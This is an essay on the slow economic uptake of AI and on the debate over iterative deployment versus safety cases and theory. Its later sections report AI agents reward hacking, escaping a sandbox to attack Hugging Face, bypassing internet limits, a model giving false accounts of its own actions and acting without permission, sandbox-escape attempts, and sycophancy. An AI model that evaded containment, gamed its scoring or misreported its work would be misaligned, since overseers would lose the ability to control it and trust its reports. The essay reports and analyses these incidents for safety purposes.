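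Most of this use is light, however. Almost a year after ChatGPT offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose one on a given day. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a global survey by the consultancy PwC that found 14 per cent of workers used generative AI daily and 6 per cent used agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves. Doctors, too, try AI more than they rely on it. In an American Medical Association survey, a majority used AI for something, but the share asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024.

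In late 2025, AI use at work seemed to have stalled. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reports that 12.1 per cent of working-age American adults used generative AI at work every day in August 2024, and 12.6 per cent a year later. It also estimates from Census data that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had slipped to 11 per cent. That estimate can't be compared with the 22 per cent figure for July 2026, because the bureau's question and the weighting both affect the result. But adoption by firms, as measured by one unchanged question, has been rising again.

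The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 per cent in November to 22 per cent in July, or half a percentage point a month. At that pace, half of firms would use AI by early 2031. But adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, in which the odds of using the technology grow at a constant rate. Those odds rose from 18/82 to 22/78, or about 29 per cent, in the eight months. If they kept growing at that rate, half of firms would use AI by late 2029. Electric motors took about ten years to go from a quarter of American factory power to half. Firms are taking up AI faster than that, but a firm can count as a user after very little use, whereas a factory had to install the motors.

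Spending has grown much faster than the number of firms. Patel's main test was revenue. He argued that companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI that could do what knowledge workers do, since those workers earn tens of trillions, and he put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude below those earnings. The gap was nearer three, since Mint gives the industry's revenue at the time as about $50 billion a year, one six-hundredth of $30 trillion. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion. Both figures come from unnamed sources and project a recent period's revenue over a whole year. Even so, the two companies were apparently taking in money at more than twice the rate of the whole industry ten months earlier.

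Patel had expected AI companies to start earning hundreds of billions by 2030, so revenue is ahead of his forecast. The rapid increase supports his view that buyers respond quickly when a model can do something they want. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that organisations slow all adoption. But AI revenue is still far below what knowledge workers earn, and it measures customers' spending, which can rise long before their output does.

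### More code, fewer extra products

AI is less visible in the output of firms. In a National Bureau of Economic Research survey, 80 per cent of firms said AI had not affected their productivity or employment, according to The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks, but describes the evidence for whole economies as early and mixed.

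McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were extending their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit was 37 per cent, no higher than the year before. Profit is an imperfect measure, because companies may pass savings on to customers when their competitors have the same tools. But if agents were already saving large sums, at least the early users would probably have reported higher profits.

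Programming should be the best place to look for large effects, since models are unusually good at it and programmers adopted them early. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads.

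A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Someone has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and get it approved. Suppose writing code takes 36 per cent of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The new time, as a share of the old, is

0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77

The team can therefore make about 1.3 times as many releases (1/0.77). Even if writing code took no time, it could make only about 1.6 times as many (1/0.64). The 36 per cent is chosen to match the result, and some of the extra activity may be code of little value, but the calculation shows that a large, real gain in one step can still have a modest effect on the whole.

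Patel could say that a more capable AI would also do the reviewing and testing, and he would probably be right about much of it. The downloads are harder for him to explain, because a company that replaced all its programmers with flawless machines would still have to find people who wanted another app.

### Why individuals move faster than output

A person can start using a chatbot in a minute, on a phone she already owns, without asking anyone. Narayanan's figures show why millions of such decisions may barely affect national output. About 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but only for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of all working hours. He converts this into a gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which implies that people produce 25 per cent more in the hours when they use AI:

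gain = share of hours × extra output in those hours = 3.5% × 25% = 0.875%

At that rate, people would have to use AI in 40 per cent of working hours to raise the whole economy's productivity by 10 per cent. A better model increases the gain in each hour of use and may encourage people to use AI for more hours, but adding more occasional users changes little.

Some of the gain also never shows up in the statistics. A worker who finishes a report an hour early may go home, or spend the hour improving the report in ways nobody measures. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in law, much of the gain goes into competition. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft documents twice as fast, they may file twice as many. Narayanan and Kapoor also think earlier software has already sped up the parts of a job that are easiest for computers, so regulation or another organisation often controls the slowest steps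 that remain.

A technology's effect on national growth also depends on the size of the industries that use it. The IMF (2025), citing the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, says that steam raised British growth appreciably only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it had been a small part of the economy. If an industry with 5 per cent of national output becomes 30 per cent more productive, national output rises by only about 1.5 per cent. AI could therefore transform programming almost completely and still have only a small effect on the national accounts.

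### How far AI resembles electrification

AI most resembles electricity in the need to reorganise work around it. Factories gained most from electricity only after their owners rearranged the work. Similarly, a law firm that bills by the hour and uses AI to draft contracts faster may earn less until it changes how it charges. Some of the reorganisation will probably come from new companies, which have no old procedures to protect, just as new factories introduced layouts designed for electricity.

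AI also needs complementary investment. Mint expects big technology companies to spend $5 trillion by 2030 on infrastructure, AI's equivalent of power stations. Customers have to make the remaining investments. Narayanan lists training, improving access to data and digitising records among the things that will become more valuable.

The comparison with electrification fails on equipment. Electrifying a factory meant buying motors, wiring and often a new building, which gave owners good reason to wait. A firm that already has computers can pay for AI monthly and cancel. A new model can reach hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release, unless its developer withholds it for safety reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this removes one cause of delay, but they think it makes adoption feel much faster than it is. People who bought a computer and a dial-up connection in the 1990s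 had years to get used to the idea while prices fell. People now have to decide whether to use each new AI ability as soon as they hear of it, and they usually decide not to.

Rapid progress in AI can also delay its adoption, because waiting may make it cheaper to adopt. Suppose a company could reorganise a department around AI for $1 million and save $400,000 a year. If next year's models will fit its existing methods better, the same change might cost only $500,000. Waiting a year would then lose $400,000 in savings but cut the cost by $500,000, so the company should wait. It should go ahead once the models improve too slowly, or the savings grow too large, for another year's wait to save money.

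Better models can shorten the delay as well. An AI model can write the program that connects it to a company's old database, or teach employees how to use it, whereas an electric motor could not draw up a new factory layout. In 1905 Detroit Edison had to send engineers to do that sort of work. If models take over enough of it, the four decades between Edison's first power station and the surge in factory productivity will be a poor guide to how long AI takes. Models cannot license themselves to practise medicine or change a firm's contracts with its customers, so adoption is likely to stay slowest where someone outside the firm has to agree.

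## The hazards of using AI before it is understood

If AI spreads slowly through the economy, people have time to find its faults before much depends on it. OpenAI has long defended a strategy based on this idea, called *iterative deployment*, in which it releases a model, watches what goes wrong, makes improvements and releases a somewhat more capable one. Altman argued in a 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, that a gradual transition would let people decide what they wanted from AI while the stakes were relatively low. In an update for a summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) still named iterative deployment as one of the foundations of its safety framework.

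Critics reply that some faults are too dangerous to discover this way. Both sides got new evidence in 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company.

### The case for learning through use

Some faults appear only when many people use a model. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, says that no group of testers, however skilled, can uncover a model's abilities and risks as well as internet users will after its release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT after its usual tests had gone well. Users found the new version absurdly flattering. A few testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI withdrew the update a few days later, only after users had complained.

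In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London defended the use of unexplained AI in medicine. He argued that doctors often rely on treatments that work for unknown reasons, and that medical explanations that sound right can be wrong. He therefore cares more about whether an AI system has proved accurate and reliable in tests than about whether anyone can explain it. The history of heart drugs supports his point about explanations. In the 1980s cardiologists gave many heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable theory that such heartbeats could lead to sudden death. When researchers tested two of the drugs against a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died during an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

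This argument supports using AI without a theory, but not without evidence. London would limit each system to the tasks it has been tested on. A program that looks for tumours in breast scans can meet that requirement, but ChatGPT can't, because its users constantly give it tasks it hasn't been tested on.

### The case for theory

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that testing cannot provide enough assurance about how a model will behave in new conditions. Two networks can do equally well on the same training data but reach their answers in different ways, so they may behave differently when conditions change. To make a model *aligned*, meaning that it tries to do what people want, developers mostly shape the data it learns from. But many solutions fit that data, and developers have little control over which one the model learns.

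Even data that points to exactly the right behaviour might not be enough. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw on a result by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. Suppose a model could learn either a simple rule that is slightly wrong or a complicated one that is right. Let g be the simple rule's extra error per training example, and c the complicated rule's extra complexity on Watanabe's scale. With n examples, and leaving out smaller terms, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple rule is

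c × ln n − g × n

If c is 100 and g is 0.001, a million examples give 1,382 − 1,000 = 382, which strongly favours the simple rule. Two million give 1,451 − 2,000 = −549, which strongly favours the right one. A model trained on too little data might therefore learn a shortcut instead of the values its developers intended.

Watanabe proved this for an idealised form of learning, not for the training that companies use. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small networks moved from a simpler solution to a more complex one, as the formula suggests. But the simpler solution worked on new examples, while the complex one relied on memorising. The mathematics explains how a dangerous shortcut could arise but gives little idea of how likely one is.

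They also argue from history that technologies pushed far beyond their normal conditions have needed theory to stay safe, and they give high-pressure steam engines as an example. American steamboats do not fit this well, because inspectors made them much safer with pressure tests and rules about water levels, neither of which required thermodynamics. Nuclear reactors are a better example. Fermi's group had to know about delayed neutrons before starting the Chicago pile, since finding out by accident could have been disastrous.

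In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) object to developers' habit of correcting models after training, which they compare to film-makers' promise to "fix it in post". OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men when asked for a chief executive, so the company secretly added words such as "female" to users' requests. This made the pictures more varied but did not remove the model's bias. Further training can also undo the safety training that developers add at the end.

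Biderman and colleagues want researchers to study how a behaviour develops during training. Researchers would be making progress if they could predict a model's properties before training finished, correct a run that was going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produced the properties they wanted. Even good predictions would not prove that they understood the model, because a curve fitted to past runs can predict the next run without explaining it.

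A correction that leaves the cause of a fault in place may still be good enough. A safety valve does nothing about an overheated furnace, but it can prevent an explosion. But a developer who does not know the cause cannot tell which untested situations will bring the fault back.

### Verified but not yet understood

In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an unreleased model, many with computer-checked proofs. A mathematician can be sure that a result with a checked proof is correct without knowing why. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, propose labelling a finding *verified* if accepted methods, such as replication or computer proof-checking, have confirmed it. They would label it *understood* only if people in the field can also explain, defend and challenge it.

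People could use a verified finding straight away, just as doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without understanding how it worked, and still use lithium that way. But any later work that relied on the finding would have to say that nobody yet understood it. Researchers would try to explain some findings first, including those whose failure would be very harmful or hard to reverse and those on which many others depend. Heidari and Mohseni concede that money spent explaining a treatment that already works can't be spent looking for new ones. They accept this partly because an AI system that has been accurate so far may fail in a new field, and somebody has to be able to notice when it does.

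The labels "understood" and "verified" suit the results that AI produces better than they suit AI itself. A correct proof stays correct, and a drug trial measures one treatment in a defined group of patients. ChatGPT is neither understood nor verified for many of the jobs people give it. Nobody can verify a general-purpose model the way they would a proof or a drug, because no list of claims covers everything its users will ask it to do.

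### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skill and had made them less likely to refuse such work for the test, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. OpenAI meant to keep the models in a *sandbox*, an environment cut off from outside systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

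OpenAI and METR published reports on the attack in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

Researchers had expected this general kind of trouble since at least 2016, when Amodei, Olah and several colleagues described *reward hacking*, in which an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. But OpenAI did not foresee that hundreds of agents would cooperate, or that they would attack a real company to learn about a test. Its engineers could not work out how strong the sandbox had to be from a general warning about reward hacking.

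Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to reports that the models had gone "rogue". She argued that they had a faulty reward function (the rule for scoring their behaviour) and were doing a task OpenAI had given them. On her account, ordinary engineering might have prevented the attack without any new theory of neural networks. She may well be right about the cause, but OpenAI's engineers still had no way to calculate what their agents would do with a faulty scoring rule, so they had to rely on the sandbox.

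The attack also exposes a gap in the argument for iterative deployment, because one of the models involved had not yet been released. Releasing models gradually limits the harm that customers can do or suffer, but it does not protect against a model that escapes during development.

### Two pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI first stopped research in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later restored some of this work under tighter security. For two weeks it also paused *reinforcement learning*, the training stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on models it intended to release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August while it tested smaller ones. OpenAI now expected staff to pause the activity if they could not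 establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert was false. It estimated that the extra monitoring added 20 per cent to the cost of running the monitored models.

On 20 September an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused training, evaluation and the use of tools for its most capable models. The incident was much less serious than the July attack, but containment had failed again after OpenAI had made it a priority for two months.

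Days later OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the paused models. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had got worse in two ways, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI found these faults in testing, before any customers encountered them. It planned to train the same underlying model further, and later in the year Epoch AI tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

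OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, still lists pausing internal training among the ways the company was slowing its own progress. In December, OpenAI said it had suspended work on its most capable models despite some competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on that statement, adds that Anthropic had delayed training new models by six weeks. Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

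### From tests before release to safety cases before training

Companies in dangerous industries have long had to write *safety cases*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI ability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

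The 2026 guidelines went further than OpenAI's earlier policy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capabilities, which could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous. It required safeguards during development only for "Critical" capabilities, which could open up new routes. The 2026 guidelines apply to advanced training runs whether or not the model has reached either level.

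卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how OpenAI's guidelines for safe training should work. The team behind a training run writes the safety case, and someone from another team writes a report looking for holes in it. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, training stops automatically. After a serious incident, researchers must look for the cause and OpenAI must publish their findings. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines at first covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. By November OpenAI also required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by its own staff, and another before release.

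Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI would be far safer if it did all this. But he worries about an approach that lists known risks, and does not think it would be an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. Similarly, the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb calculated carefully but left out a reaction. Mowshowitz also wants OpenAI to count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stops it.

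OpenAI is also the main judge of its own evidence. In November it signed agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo planned to place six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether training had encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, whether tests could provoke this behaviour, whether any model had tried it in internal use, and whether monitors would detect it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

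Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's short contracts give them much less, since they cannot read the company's internal messages and can talk to only some of its staff. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed said the arrangement made it easy to hide things. Even so, outsiders with access to unreleased models and training records can check claims that the public would otherwise have to trust.

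In December Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that every company should have to prove its safeguards were adequate before its models exceeded an agreed level of ability. They left enforcement open. They wanted to base the levels mainly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. Perplexity alone would be a poor trigger because it barely separates GPT-5.2 from the much weaker GPT-4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that it misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies.

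These steps bring AI closer to the rule Frances Kelsey applied to thalidomide, under which a product stays off the market until there is good evidence that it is safe. But Kelsey worked for the government, and the drug company had to convince her. OpenAI writes its own safety cases, and its own managers decide whether they are good enough.

### Whether a safety case amounts to a theory

Most of the evidence in these safety cases comes from tests, and tests alone support only limited conclusions. If a model behaves well in n independent tests, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.03 per cent, or 300 failures a day if customers gave the model a million tasks daily. This limit holds only if the tests resemble the tasks customers set.

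Safety tests also depend on the model behaving the same way in testing as in use. A boiler does, but a language model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned, has warned of this, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. OpenAI tells developers in its guidelines to check for this difference, but a model that hid it well enough would pass the check too.

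A predictive theory would let developers calculate how a planned training run would make a model behave. No safety case for an advanced AI model yet rests on such a calculation. The closest practice in OpenAI's guidelines is the search for causes after a serious incident, when researchers repeat part of the training without a suspected ingredient to see whether the misbehaviour disappears. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to do this sort of work routinely rather than only after serious incidents.

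A good safety case can therefore provide evidence before use without providing a theory, as the boiler tests of 1852 did. Those tests worked partly because inspectors could raise the pressure to one and a half times the level allowed in service. Nobody knows how to test an AI model with a similar margin, because nobody can list the conditions it will be used in or measure on a single scale how demanding they are.

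### How well AI meets the conditions for learning from use

Robinson thinks it is now too dangerous for the AI industry to learn from its accidents. He wrote in October that "the time for trial and error is over", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He argued that iterative deployment guarantees periodic failures and that AI companies should work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where one person's mistake does not lead to disaster. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Nuclear plants and airports also learn from accidents, so his comparison leaves room for learning from use but implies that a company should first make sure each accident will be small.

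Earlier technologies were safer to improve through use when people could see failures quickly. AI meets this condition fairly well, because computers can record everything an agent does. But OpenAI didn't connect the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until a week after the attack ended. OpenAI has also found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. GPT-6.1 Astra made false reports about its own actions, which would have hidden some failures from the users best placed to notice them.

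The damage from each failure has been limited so far, and the July attack harmed a company's security rather than anyone's health. That may not last, because a defect in a model is present in every copy, while a defective boiler endangered only one boat. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of test runs. At that rate, a company that ran the test 1,000 times should expect about 15 attempts and would have to contain all of them.

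A developer can easily reverse a mistake when the model runs only on the developer's computers, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. But nobody can recall a model that the public has downloaded, or private data that an agent has leaked. In 2025, OpenAI made "instantaneous or irremediable" harm one of its criteria for deciding which risks to prepare for in advance. The risks it chose were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. By OpenAI's own reasoning, trial and error is a poor way to learn about these risks.

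AI fails the condition that use should grow slowly, since a new model can reach a huge number of people on the day of its release. The technology also changes while people are learning about it. If people need a year to recognise a gradual harm, then at the recent pace they will by then be using models that can handle tasks about ten times as long as the models that caused the harm could, and what they have learned may no longer apply.

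Some uses meet the conditions more easily than others. An assistant that drafts letters for a person to check makes mistakes that are mostly visible, small and easy to correct, so its developer can reasonably learn from them. An agent that can hack into computers and work for days without supervision could do serious damage before anyone noticed. Developers need good evidence that such an agent is safe before they release it, and before any training that could let it reach the outside world.
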